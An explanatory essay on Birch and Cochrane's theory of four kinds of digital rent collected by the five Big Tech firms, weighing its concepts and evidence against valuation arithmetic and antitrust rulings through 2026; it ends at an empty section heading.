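# Birch and Cochrane's four forms of digital rentiership in Big Tech

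## What is digital rentiership, and what was the article meant to explain?

Digital rentiership is how technology companies make and collect income from things they own or control, rather than from producing and selling goods. In *Big Tech*, Birch and Cochrane (2021) used the concept to explain the power of Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta) and Alphabet (Google's owner). They argued that these five "Big Tech" companies draw on four emerging kinds of economic rent: enclave rents, expected monopoly rents, engagement rents and reflexivity rents.

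Kean Birch was then an associate professor in the Faculty of Environmental and Urban Change at York University in Toronto, and D.T. Cochrane was a postdoctoral fellow there with a background in economics. They wrote for readers in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how technology, knowledge and social institutions shape one another. *Science as Culture*, an STS journal that Birch co-edited, published the article online on 26 May 2021 and in print in the first issue of its 2022 volume. In *CFP*, Birch (2020) had invited short papers for a forum on Big Tech, with key words but no abstracts, which he and another editor would review without outside referees. The article has that format, so it probably went through this lighter review. It is a short conceptual essay with examples, closer to a proposal for how to look at these companies than to a tested theory.

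### The setting in late 2020

The article opens with two lawsuits. Associated Press' *Justice Dept. files landmark antitrust lawsuit against Google* (2020) reported the first on 20 October 2020, the same day Birch's call for papers went out. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues Monopolist Google For Violating Antitrust Laws*, the department and eleven states accused Google of using contracts to protect its monopolies in search and search advertising. Some contracts forbade the preinstallation of rival search services, and others made Google the default search engine in Apple's browser. In December the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, sued Facebook. The FTC (2020) alleged that Facebook had removed threats to its social-networking monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and by imposing conditions on outside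 software developers.

Both suits followed a report on digital markets by the Democratic majority on a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *U.S. House Report on Competition in Digital Markets Focuses on Big Tech* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, puts the report at 449 pages and the investigation at sixteen months, though Birch and Cochrane say the investigation took nearly two years. The U.S. House Judiciary Committee's *Judiciary Antitrust Subcommittee Investigation Reveals Digital Economy Highly Concentrated* (2020) lists Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook as the companies whose dominance the investigation examined. Microsoft, the fifth company in the article, was not among them.

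Birch and Cochrane wanted to explain why politicians of all parties in the United States, Australia, Canada and the European Union had become so worried about Big Tech firms. They attribute the worry mainly to the firms' control over access to products and infrastructure that people rely on every day. They think antitrust law addresses only part of this power. A court can undo a merger or strike out an exclusive contract without changing the terms of service, technical standards and data practices through which a company governs everyone who uses its products. Birch and Cochrane use the concept of rentiership to analyze all of these together.

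### Economic rent

In everyday speech, rent is what a tenant pays a landlord. Economists use the term more narrowly to mean income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what it takes to bring that thing into use. Much of the monthly payment on a flat covers construction and repairs, so only the extra that a tenant pays for the flat's location in the middle of a crowded city is economic rent.

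Farmland shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose three fields take the same labour, seed and tools to work. The best yields 100 bushels of wheat, the next 80, and the worst 60, which just covers the farmer's costs and living. Nobody will pay to use the worst field. A farmer will pay up to 40 bushels to use the best one, because at any lower price he is better off there than on the worst. The landlord collects those 40 bushels for owning the field. If the population then grows, wheat becomes more expensive, and a fourth field that yields only 50 bushels becomes worth ploughing. The owner of the best field can now charge 50 bushels without having done any work.

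This is the "differential rent" that David Ricardo described in 1817. Birch and Ward (2023) trace the idea's later history in *Introduction*. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), Henry George blamed the private monopoly of land rents for many social ills, and in 1890 Alfred Marshall extended the concept beyond land to the short-term advantages that other productive resources can bring. Economists then largely lost interest. Followers of John Bates Clark treated land as one factor of production among others, each earning roughly what it contributed, which left little room for unearned income. By the middle of the twentieth century, rent had come to mean a payment above the competitive price. Unlike Ricardo's concept, this definition treats a competitive market as normal and rent as a departure from it.

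### From rent-seeking to rentiership

The theory of rent-seeking, which Gordon Tullock and Anne Krueger developed in the 1960s and 1970s, builds on that later meaning. If a government limits sugar imports and hands out a fixed number of licences, for example, sugar becomes more expensive at home and the licence holders keep the difference between the foreign and domestic prices. Companies then spend money trying to win the next round of licences from officials. This spending is called rent-seeking because it produces no sugar and only helps companies capture that difference, and the obvious remedy is for the government to stop intervening.

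Birch and Cochrane take a different view of markets, which they call "Polanyian" after the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Polanyi argued that societies make markets through laws and institutions. If that is right, there is no natural market for lobbyists to distort. Governments create patents and copyrights, companies write the terms of service and privacy policies that much of the trade in personal data depends on, and investors and analysts decide what a stream of future income is worth. This work creates both the market and the rents. Birch therefore uses "rentiership" to mean actively making and collecting rents through ownership or control of assets, which a company can do without lobbying officials.

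*Technoscience Rent* (Birch, 2019), which sets out the theory, opens with press reports that American farmers were buying black-market software from Ukraine to hack their own tractors. The manufacturers held copyright in the tractors' software, and the licence agreements forbade farmers to tamper with it, so even a farmer who had paid for a tractor in full needed the manufacturer's permission to repair it. The manufacturer's control comes from copyright law, a contract and code, rather than from a bribe or a government quota, and it gives the company a way to keep earning from a product it has already sold.

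A drawback of this approach is that if no natural competitive market exists, it is hard to say what a rent is in excess of. Birch and Cochrane partly concede this when they write that the concept of rent depends on a commitment to the idea that markets can be competitive. They offer no other benchmark, so their framework can be used to describe how a company secures an income but not to determine how much of that income is rent. Baines and Hager, in *Rentiership and Intellectual Monopoly in Contemporary Capitalism*, see the same difficulty across the field and suggest that it explains why so few researchers have tried to measure rentiership from companies' accounts.

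A second dispute is over whether the term "rentiership" implies blame. Birch often contrasts rentiership with entrepreneurship, meaning the making and selling of new things. Before the Big Tech article, Birch, Chiappetta and Artyushina (2020) took this contrast furthest in *The problem of innovation in technoscientific capitalism*. They argued that the pursuit of rents increasingly drives innovation, as the conversion of personal data into a private asset shows, and that innovation may therefore itself be a problem. Yet Birch, Ward and Tretter (2022), in *Introduction*, a guest editorial for a journal issue on "techno-economic rentiership", say that the word describes a process and does not sort revenue into good profit and bad rent. Birch and Ward's 2023 introduction to another collection keeps the contrast with entrepreneurship as a useful simplification and reports the objections to it.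 Marxist contributors in particular reject the idea that productive capitalism is the good kind, because they see rent as another expression of how capital exploits labour. The Big Tech article fits neither position neatly, because it defines rentiership neutrally but concludes that the new rents undermine other people's capacity to shape the future.

### The definition and its parts

Birch and Cochrane define digital rentiership as "the construction and extraction of value" by extending ownership or control over assets through technological and economic means. In other words, a company uses technology, contracts and property rights to extend its hold over something that will bring in money, then collects the money. They say the value often comes from scarcity (natural or artificial), quality or productivity.

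"Construction" comes before "extraction" because somebody has to create a rent before anybody can collect it. Birch and Cochrane give the example of Uber, which placed a digital intermediary between existing taxis and passengers and could then demand both a toll and a great deal of data. The phrase "ownership or control" is also deliberate, because a company can profit from things it does not own. No firm owns its customers, but it can control who gets access to them and charge for it. Unlike land, which is scarce whatever anyone does, a data file costs almost nothing to copy, so whoever wants to charge for it must first make it scarce by keeping others out.

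In this literature, an asset is something that a person or company owns or controls, and values, for the future income it should bring. Birch and Ward (2024), in *Assetization and the ‘new asset geographies’*, describe it as both a resource and a piece of property, because it has to generate income and somebody has to hold a right to that income. A commodity, by contrast, is made for sale, and its maker earns from it once. Birch and Muniesa (2020), in *Assetization*, illustrate the difference with a coat and a piece of music. The buyer of a coat can wear it however they like, but the owner of a copyright can keep controlling what buyers do with the recording. Assets and commodities also differ in supply. When coats become expensive, more manufacturers make them and the price falls, but nobody can produce another copy of a particular plot of land or a particular copyright, however expensive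 it becomes.

The price of an asset therefore depends on expectations. Investors add up the income they expect in each future year and discount it, meaning that they count a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today, and count it for less still if it is uncertain. For an asset that pays the same sum every year for ever, the calculation reduces to the yearly income divided by the discount rate:

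value = yearly income ÷ discount rate

An asset that yields $100 a year is worth $1,000 to an investor who requires a 10% return and $2,000 to one who accepts 5%. A company can therefore double the value of what it owns, without earning more, by persuading investors that its future is safer. For this reason, Birch and Muniesa treat valuation as something that managers, analysts and lawyers continually work on.

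The article often uses the term "performative" for a claim or measure that helps to bring about what it describes. (The everyday sense, of doing something for show, is unrelated.) A simple example is a rumour that a bank will fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and so makes the bank fail. Birch and Muniesa's example from finance is the capital asset pricing model, a formula for the return that an investor should require for bearing a given risk. It began as economic theory, but investors then used it in their own decisions, so it helped to produce the valuations it was supposed to explain.

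Birch and Cochrane apply the word "performative" both to investors' forecasts about a company and to the definitions that economists use. Whether a company counts as a monopolist, for instance, depends on how someone defines the market and which ratio they use to measure concentration within it. The point about definitions is fairly safe. Calling a forecast performative is a causal claim, so it needs evidence that the belief, rather than some other advantage of the company, produced the result.

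### Why "ecosystem" and not "platform"

Most earlier writing on rent in the digital economy dealt with platforms, the services that bring together users, sellers, advertisers and others. *The Internet of Landlords* (Sadowski, 2020), for example, treats the platform as the flagship of a new model of capitalism. Birch and Cochrane study a wider unit, the ecosystem, which consists of the devices, platforms, users, developers and payment systems that a company ties together, along with the contracts, legal rights and technical standards that hold them in place. Facebook's ecosystem includes the social network, its rules and users, the likes and comments the company uses to measure those users, and other products such as WhatsApp and the Oculus virtual-reality headset.

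The choice follows from the theory that rents come from law, technology and valuation working together, since a study of the platform alone would then miss much of how a company makes them. Apple's App Store is a platform, for example, but Apple's hold on customers also depends on the phone, the operating system and the agreements that developers sign.

Birch and Cochrane also use the term because the companies themselves talk about "ecosystems" in financial reports and calls with investors. This is useful evidence of how executives see their business, but it also means that the main analytical term comes partly from the firms under study, which have good reason to prefer a word that suggests natural growth to one that suggests control. The term is also so broad, covering devices, people, contracts and standards, that it is hard to tell where an ecosystem ends. One company's ecosystem can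 also overlap with another's, since someone who opens Facebook on an iPhone is using both Facebook's and Apple's.

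## How does each of the four rents work?

### Enclave rents

A company that runs an ecosystem can earn rent from it when the company can decide who gets in and on what terms. Birch and Cochrane call this revenue enclave rents. They list four things the company controls: the devices, apps and platforms; the data users generate; the rules for users and developers; and the enforcement of the ecosystem's standards. The rules and their enforcement let the company control the rest. A phone maker that wrote rules for app developers but could not remove an app that broke them would struggle to charge anyone for access.

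Advertisers, software developers and hardware makers pay for access because the users are there. Scholars disagree about whether users pay too. In earlier work on data, Birch, Chiappetta and Artyushina argued that users pay in personal data, and that they are captive because no rival service reaches as many of the people they know. A 2021 post from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, objects that this argument holds only if data is a resource like oil or gold, which its author doubts. The objection doesn't undermine the concept of enclave rents, because Birch and Cochrane define them as revenue, and much of that revenue comes from outsiders who buy access to users.

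Birch and Cochrane describe three methods for turning control into money, one of which is restricting access to data. Other digital firms need data on how people behave to develop products, and the company that runs a large ecosystem has more of it than they do. If the company sold copies, the buyers could resell them or build a rival, so it does better to keep the data and sell the use of it, for example by showing an advert only to people who fit a description.

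Companies can also lock users in through contracts and technical limits. Suppose switching to a rival phone would require a user to buy $100 worth of apps again and spend a day moving her photos and messages, a chore she would pay $50 to avoid. Her current phone maker can then charge her up to $150 more than the rival does for an equally good phone without losing her. Limits on interoperability (the ability of different firms' products to work together) increase that amount. Companies often justify these limits by promising a smoother experience within their ecosystem, and sometimes they deliver it.

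The company can also favour its own products. If an outside developer charges $10 for a music app and the company takes $3, the developer keeps $7. The company can sell a similar app for $8, undercutting the developer while still receiving a dollar more per customer than the developer does. It can also make the outside app more awkward to use, which Birch and Cochrane say Apple does to Spotify.

Enclave rents may not all be rent in the strict sense. Sadowski compares a platform to a shopping mall whose owner takes a cut of everything that happens there. Some of what the shopkeepers pay covers the cost of the building, and Sadowski classes this as Marx's second form of differential rent, which comes from investing in a property to make it more productive. He thinks platforms are aiming for absolute rent, which owners get by creating and enforcing monopoly conditions themselves. Enclave rents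 include both kinds. A fee that pays for running an app store counts, and so does a fee that developers accept because they have no other way to reach the users, although most economists who study rent would be interested only in the latter.

### Expected monopoly rents

A company can profit from a monopoly it does not have if enough investors expect it to have one. Investors pay more for its shares, and lenders accept lower interest. The company uses this cheap capital to buy competitors. With fewer competitors, its future income looks safer, so investors discount that income less and value the company even more highly. Birch and Cochrane add that a high valuation can discourage investors from backing rivals and help a company lobby for favourable regulation. They think the cycle can continue even if greater control never brings in more revenue.

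They describe this loop only in words. The standard formula for valuing a growing income gives an idea of how strong it could be:

V = CF / (r − g)

V is the value of the company, CF is next year's cash flow, r is the discount rate and g is the cash flow's growth rate. This is the earlier formula, income divided by the discount rate, adjusted for growth. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from the article.

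If a company has a cash flow of $10 million that grows by 3% a year, and investors require a return of 10%, it is worth $10 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or about $143 million. If investors become convinced that it will dominate its market and so accept 8%, its value rises to $10 million ÷ (0.08 − 0.03), or $200 million, although it has not sold anything more. Buying a rival for $20 million now costs 10% of the company's value instead of 14%. If the purchase reassures investors enough that they accept 7%, the company is worth $250 million, and the next $20 million rival costs 8% of its value.

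The loop depends on investors favouring this company in particular. If interest rates fell for everybody, a rival with a cash flow of $1.4 million and the same growth would rise in value too, from $20 million to $28 million, which is still 14% of the larger company's value. It is also hard to tell from a share price why it rose. The company would be worth the same $200 million if investors still required 10% but expected growth of 5%, perhaps because it had a better product.

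Nitzan and Bichler, in *Capitalization*, offer a way to separate two outcomes that Birch and Cochrane put under one heading. They define "hype" as the earnings investors expected divided by actual earnings. If investors expect $20 million a year and the company earns $10 million, hype is 2. A belief in future monopoly is performative in the full sense only when it fulfils itself. Hype then ends up at 1, because the belief helped to produce the earnings, and customers eventually face higher prices or worse terms. When the belief is wrong, the investors who bought late lose money.

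It can take a long time to find out which of these has happened. Nitzan and Bichler report a correlation of 0.94 between share prices and earnings for large US companies from 1871 to 2006. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two series that both grow for more than a century will almost always correlate strongly. Nitzan and Bichler also note that the values of individual firms often depart from their earnings for long periods.

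Birch and Cochrane's main example is Amazon, but the only event they describe is California's vote on Proposition 22 in November 2020. The measure passed, allowing ride-hailing companies to keep treating drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. Claims Journal (2020) reported that 58% of voters supported it and that Uber's shares rose 16% and Lyft's 18% the next day. In *Uber and Lyft gain $13 billion in combined market value*, Birch and Cochrane's source for the case, Mohamed attributes up to $11 billion of the gain to Uber. Birch and Cochrane say the vote led directly to the increase, "on the back of expected future revenues".

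The vote probably did cause the increase, but avoided labour costs are a simpler explanation than expected monopoly. According to a Reuters calculation in the Claims Journal report, reclassifying drivers could have cost each company more than $392 million a year. With the same 10% discount rate and 3% growth as above, avoiding that cost forever is worth $5.6 billion to each company, or $11.2 billion together, which is most of the $13 billion. The estimate fits the individual companies poorly, since Uber gained more and Lyft less, and investors had presumably allowed for some chance of a win beforehand. A Credit Suisse analyst also thought the result might hold back similar rules elsewhere, which would save more. Still, labour costs account for much of the rise without assuming monopoly. The monopoly explanation also doesn't fit well with both companies gaining. If investors had expected one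 of them to take over the market, good news for that one should have been bad news for the other.

Much of the burden fell on drivers, who gave up the prospect of employee status in return for minimum pay rates, healthcare subsidies and accident insurance. Proposition 22 looks a lot like rent-seeking in Tullock and Krueger's sense, because the companies and their allies spent more than $205 million campaigning for a rule that favoured the companies.

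### Engagement rents

Birch and Cochrane explain engagement rents by applying Ricardo's differential rent, the extra that a good field earns over the worst one in use, to users instead of fields. A company collects data on its users, infers what they are likely to do, ranks them, and sells those inferences or uses them to develop products. The most valuable users are those who engage regularly, predictably and without thinking about it.

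Here is an invented example with three users, each of whom costs $5 a year to serve:

| User | Yearly revenue | Cost to serve | Surplus over the least valuable user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $5 | $35 |
| B | $15 | $5 | $10 |
| C | $5 | $5 | $0 |

User A provides $35 of the $45 surplus. The company could spend up to $35 a year to keep her without losing money, but it has no reason to spend anything to keep C. Ranking therefore affects how companies treat people as well as how much they earn from them. Birch and Cochrane, drawing on the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, argue that people whom an algorithm rates as wealthier or more active will receive better offers, not just better-targeted adverts. They give China's Social Credit system as a strong example of such ranking, though a government does not earn a rent from its citizens' engagement just by scoring them.

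The comparison with land works best for explaining who keeps the surplus. In Ricardo's theory, the surplus goes to the landlord because farmers compete with each other. Similarly, when advertisers bid against each other for user A's attention, the surplus goes to the company that controls access to her.

The comparison with Ricardo works less well elsewhere. In his theory, the cost of farming the worst field sets the price of corn, and with it the rents on better land. User C doesn't set a price in this way, so if he leaves, A still brings in $40, unless she was there to talk to him. Without this mechanism, the calculation only ranks customers by profitability, which a bank or an airline could also do.

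In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo also limited rent to payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". If a tenant paid more for a farm because someone had drained, manured and fenced it, Ricardo counted the extra as a return on capital. Companies similarly invest in getting users to engage. Suppose $3 spent on notifications and recommendations raises B's yearly revenue from $15 to $25. Ricardo would have called at least some of the extra $10 profit. Marx's second form of differential rent fits this case better because, as Birch and Ward explain, it covers both land and the capital invested in improving it.

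Mobile games are the most concrete case. Nieborg (2015), in *Crushing Candy*, argued that free games such as Candy Crush Saga turn players into a commodity. Birch and Cochrane prefer the term "player assets" because a player can keep generating revenue and companies can buy and sell the same player repeatedly.

*Free-to-play Games and App Advertising* (Nieborg, 2017) describes this trade, drawing on industry documents, observation at a developer and 25 interviews with people in app advertising. A developer pays to advertise its game inside other apps, and getting one player to install it costs from 50 cents to $12 or more. The game is free, and on average only 1% to 10% of players ever spend money in it, so a few heavy spenders, whom the industry calls "whales", have to cover the cost of acquiring everybody else. The industry's rule is that the revenue from a player over their lifetime in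 the game must exceed the cost of acquiring them (LTV > CPA). If a developer pays $4 per player and 5% of players spend money, each paying player has to bring in more than $80 on average to cover the advertising, leaving aside any income from showing adverts.

Developers therefore try to identify likely spenders early. People who buy something soon after installing a game tend to spend more later, so a developer can track them by their device and show them a discount in another app. But other developers bid up the price of reaching the same people, and Nieborg reports that the cost of acquiring players rose steadily through 2015. Some of the surplus from a whale must then go to whoever sells the advertising space. In Ricardo's terms, the developer is the farmer who pays the rent. Small developers also lose their best players, because they earn their living by selling advertising space to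 a few rich studios, which use it to find and take those players.

"Asset" is a slightly loose term for a player, because nobody owns players and they tend to lose interest in free games quickly. The developer controls some data and a way of reaching the player until they leave.

### Reflexivity rents

Reflexivity rents are gains from deliberately exploiting the rules and algorithms of an ecosystem. Birch and Cochrane's category ranges from accepted business practice to conduct that may be illegal.

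Search engine optimisation is a mild example. The owner of an online shop works out what seems to move a page up in search results and rewrites her own pages to match. Some customers who would have bought from a competitor now buy from her. However, the search company can change its algorithm with little notice and wipe out her gain. Birch and Cochrane say the survival of many small digital firms depends on how well they understand and respond to such changes.

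Click farms sell the appearance of popularity. They hire people to click on links, like posts and write comments as if they were ordinary users. If the clicks are on adverts, advertisers can end up paying for attention they did not get. Click farms also damage engagement rents, because a company that ranks its users by their activity will misjudge them if much of that activity is fake.

Birch and Cochrane most harshly criticize ecosystem owners who change the rules to cut costs or raise their "take rate", the share they keep of each sale. They cite research on Uber as one example. Suppose Uber raises its share of a $100 fare from $20 to $25. Its income from the ride rises by 25% and the driver's falls from $80 to $75, although the ride and the fare are the same.

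The category therefore includes both outsiders who game a company's system and companies that exploit their own users. Both exploit rules, but Uber has much more power than the shop owner, because it sets its own take rate while the shop owner has to guess how the ranking works. Birch and Cochrane partly acknowledge this difference when they say that some reflexivity rents are a kind of backlash against Big Tech, which could hardly be true of rents that Big Tech collects itself.

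Their definition of digital rentiership makes the combination harder to defend, because it requires someone to extend ownership or control over an asset. An owner that changes the take rate is using control it already has. A competitor could copy almost everything a click farm controls by hiring more people. A high search ranking is at least scarce, since only one page can come first, but the shop owner does not control it. If ten shops each pay a consultant to get them to the top, nine will fail. They are competing much as companies compete for import licences, except that a private company decides who wins.

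### Four kinds of rent or four aspects of one?

Birch and Cochrane concede that real practices cut across the four forms. WeWork, which rented out shared offices, was briefly valued at more than $40 billion, partly because it said it offered an entire lifestyle, not just a workspace. Investors were valuing an enclave they expected the company to build, so the example belongs under both enclave rents and expected monopoly rents. In the computer game Fortnite, dedicated players collect items that are available only for a limited time and then sell their accounts, items included. Engagement makes the account valuable, but the player makes money from it by exploiting the game's rules. The trade has also given criminals a reason to hack accounts and sell them.

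Older kinds of rent also overlap. Baines and Hager quote the land rent scholars Callum Ward and Manuel Aalbers, who wrote that different forms of land rent "may be at work simultaneously and are empirically indistinguishable", because the tenant pays a single lump sum.

Another problem with the four digital rents is that they are defined by different criteria. "Enclave" describes what the company controls, "engagement" why some users bring in more than others, "expected monopoly" when the gain arrives, and "reflexivity" how someone obtains it. A single advertising sale could involve all four if the company controls access to the user, the user is unusually active, the company has just changed its auction rules in its own favour, and its share price already reflects years of similar sales. Anyone who estimated the four rents separately and added them up would count some of the same money several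 times.

A better test is whether each rent could exist without the others. Enclave rents could, because a company might charge every developer the same flat fee and never rank users. Engagement rents depend on an enclave, since without one a company would have to compete with rivals for its best users until most of the surplus was gone. They are better understood as the reason some parts of an enclave earn more than others. When an owner resets its own rules, it increases its enclave rents. Expected monopoly rents are more independent, because a company can profit from investors' beliefs before it controls much.

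That leaves two fairly distinct kinds of gain, one from present control and one from expected future control. Engagement and rule changes affect the size of the first. Outsiders who game an ecosystem fit neither kind well, and Birch and Cochrane's framework might be clearer if it treated them separately.

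## What evidence comes from the five companies, and does it hold up?

### Market value

Birch and Cochrane first look at the size of the five companies, using Compustat, a database of company accounts, to plot each company's market value (the total value of its shares) from 1990 to 2019. The five made up about 25% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and Apple alone was worth more than the smallest 167 companies in the index combined. Each had grown much faster than the 200 largest US firms, whose average value rose by 10% a year.

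| Company | Period | Yearly growth | Total growth | Total growth at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2010–2019 | 18% | 4.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Google | 2013–2019 | 22% | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Microsoft | 2013–2019 | 27% | 4.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Facebook | 2013–2019 | 37% | 6.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Amazon | 2015–2019 | 45% | 4.4-fold | 1.5-fold |

The comparison makes the growth of Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon look stronger because it measures each company from the start of its rise. Apple's period starts when it overtook Microsoft. For example, a share price that stays flat for five years and then grows by 27% a year for six has grown by only 14% a year over the whole eleven.

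A better product can raise a company's market value as much as a monopoly can, so a high value does not show why investors expect so much income. Market values also swing too much to track a company's control over its ecosystem. *Big Tech Rentiership and the Techno-Feudal Hypothesis*, Stan's study of the five companies' accounts, reports that the companies lost $3.8 trillion in value in 2022 and rebounded strongly in 2023. Meta's value fell by 71%, but its hold over its users can hardly have shrunk that much in a year.

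### The examples, company by company

The evidence on Apple is the most specific. Birch and Cochrane quote the House subcommittee's conclusion that Apple uses its control of the iPhone's operating system and the App Store to shut out rivals and favour its own products. Their example of Spotify is plausible because Apple sells a competing service, Apple Music. Their evidence on iMessage is weaker. It comes from Facebook's earnings call for the last quarter of 2020, on which executives named Apple as one of Facebook's biggest competitors and called iMessage a "key linchpin" of Apple's ecosystem. The FTC had just sued Facebook as a monopolist, so Facebook had good reason to emphasise the competition it faced.

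Facebook provides examples of three of the four rents. First, it required new users of its Oculus headsets to have a Facebook account, which let it combine headset data with its other data about them. (In 2022, Meta replaced this requirement with a separate Meta account.) Second, its "social graph", the record of whom and what each user is connected to, helps it decide what a user is worth to advertisers. *Personal Data Governance in the Big Tech Era* (Birch, 2023) adds the House report's allegation that Facebook selectively cut competitors off from this graph, which users cannot take to another service. Third, advertisers sued Facebook, accusing it of exaggerating how many people their adverts could reach.

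The article presents Amazon as the main example of expected monopoly rents but identifies no cheap loan, acquisition or investor forecast. Its evidence is a citation to a popular business book and the 45% growth rate. The companies' accounts fit the theory poorly. Microsoft, not Amazon, spent the most on acquisitions after 2008, and Stan finds that the five generally spent a smaller share of revenue on acquisitions than other large companies did. (His figures cover only cash purchases, and a small purchase can still remove an important rival, as Facebook's purchase of Instagram may have done.) Amazon's net profits came largely from its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, so investors may have been right about Amazon's future even if it never monopolized retail.

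The article has little evidence of its own about Google. It reports that Google led the five in using the word "ecosystem" with investors, and that Apple used it most by 2020, but using the word doesn't show that a company controls an ecosystem. The House report is more useful. It alleges that Google used its Android phone system to make its own search engine the default, and that it acted for both buyers and sellers of online advertising.

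Birch and Cochrane include Microsoft in their market-value data but barely mention it afterwards. The House investigation left Microsoft out, so they could not draw on its report as they did for the other four companies. The article doesn't make a case for including Microsoft, though one would not be hard to make, since copyright in Windows gives the company a legal monopoly over software that many businesses depend on.

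### Users as the asset

Birch and Cochrane also mention an analysis of nine years of earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer questions from financial analysts, but they give no counts. The analysis belongs to a companion study, *Data as asset?*, which they wrote with Callum Ward. Cochrane says in *Exploring how personal data is accounted for, governed, and valued* that the researchers had planned to interview people in California or the UK, but the pandemic made travel impossible, so they turned to financial disclosures and calls. They summarize the results in Duke University's *What Kind of Asset is Our Digital Personal Data?* (2021).

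Birch and Cochrane first looked for personal data on balance sheets. Among the 200 largest US companies, intangible assets (patents, brands and other things without physical form) had risen from less than 1% of all assets to more than 30% by 2016. If personal data were recorded as an asset, the share should have been even higher at Big Tech companies. Intangibles made up less than 10% of assets at Amazon and Google and 15% at Facebook. At all three, tangible assets, such as buildings and equipment, had more than doubled as a proportion of total assets since the company went public.

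The researchers then ran a quantitative text analysis on about ten years of calls. The phrase "personal data" hardly came up. Analysts asked about "monetization", and they wanted the companies to monetize users.

Birch, Cochrane and Ward concluded that the companies turn users and their engagement into assets, rather than personal data, which they cannot legally own. A company defines what counts as a user or a click, places users in an ecosystem, and uses contracts and technical limits to keep these measurements to itself. Investors then value the revenue they expect from those users. The researchers call this "techcraft", after political scientist James C. Scott's work on how states make their populations measurable. The finding revises the earlier paper by Birch, Chiappetta and Artyushina, which treated personal data as the asset.

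This is good evidence of how executives and analysts talk. The near-absence of "personal data" is harder to interpret, because executives had good reason to avoid the phrase in public after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 and could call the same thing "targeting". Talk about users also doesn't show that the income is rent, since ordinary businesses such as gyms report their member numbers to investors too.

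The balance sheets show even less, since accounting rules leave out most of the intangibles that a company develops itself. Stan estimated the missing ones from spending on research, sales and administration. On that basis, intangibles other than goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another) made up 26.4% of the five companies' assets in 2023, slightly more than at other large firms. At Amazon they made up over two-thirds. Because that share can also come out under 10%, depending mainly on the method, the balance sheet is a poor guide to which of Amazon's assets is most important.

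### What the courts have found

Since 2021, courts have tested several of the allegations on which the article relies. Under US antitrust law, judges had to decide whether a company had monopoly power in a particular market and whether it gained or kept that power unlawfully, but not whether it collected rent. Their findings are still relevant because enclave rents require control over access, and judges have looked closely at who has it.

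The Google cases support the article most. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. He also found that it had charged more for search text adverts than it could have under competition. This finding is about the closest anyone has come to showing that some of this income is rent in the strict sense. In 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google also held illegal monopolies in "ad tech", the tools websites and advertisers use to trade advertising space.

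Neither judge broke up Google. Brinkema ordered it to open up its ad placement technology, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Mehta let it keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine, but without exclusive contracts. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticizes both judges for leaving Google with the tools it uses against competitors. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. The states suing Google want the appeals court to ban payments for default status. Otherwise, they argue in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The loop they describe resembles the one behind expected monopoly rents, except that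 Google pays with past earnings rather than capital raised on investors' expectations.

The search ruling could still be overturned. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports Google's argument that it competed on the merits, which antitrust law never forbids. Google and the Justice Department have asked the court to hear their appeals as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

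In the Meta case, by contrast, Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC is asking an appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). In reply, Meta claims that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026).

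If Meta's figures are right, they weaken the idea that people are captive because their friends are there, since someone who mostly watches strangers' videos can do that on TikTok. The figures fit engagement rents better, because a feed of strangers' posts depends on predicting what will hold each user's attention, which is what Birch and Cochrane say Meta sells.

Some of Facebook's users have sued too. They argue, much as Birch, Chiappetta and Artyushina did, that the company's monopoly let it take their personal data without compensation. The users lost in the lower court and were trying to revive the claim in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026).

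The advertisers' suit over inflated reach, *DZ Reserve v. Meta*, is the article's main example of a reflexivity rent collected by Big Tech itself. In March 2024, a federal appeals court allowed the advertisers to seek damages as a group but did not decide whether Facebook had misled them. Even if Facebook did, the gain looks more like profit from deception than rent, because a company that controls nothing scarce could also deceive customers about what they are buying.

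The App Store disputes had a mixed legal result but provide good evidence of control. In 2021, a federal judge ruled that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had not proved that Apple was an illegal monopolist under federal law. She also found that Apple had broken California law by stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay, and ordered it to allow links to outside payment pages. Apple then charged a 27% commission on purchases made through those links, compared with its usual 30%, and in April 2025 the judge held it in contempt. Apple didn't process these payments, so the small reduction suggests that most of the usual fee had little to do with processing. The fee could still cover other services, such as hosting apps and supplying developer tools, so it isn't necessarily all rent.

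The European Commission agreed with the article about Spotify. In March 2024, it fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The US monopolization trials against Apple and Amazon had not yet begun when Brinkema's decision became public in September 2026, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

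### Rent or ordinary profit?

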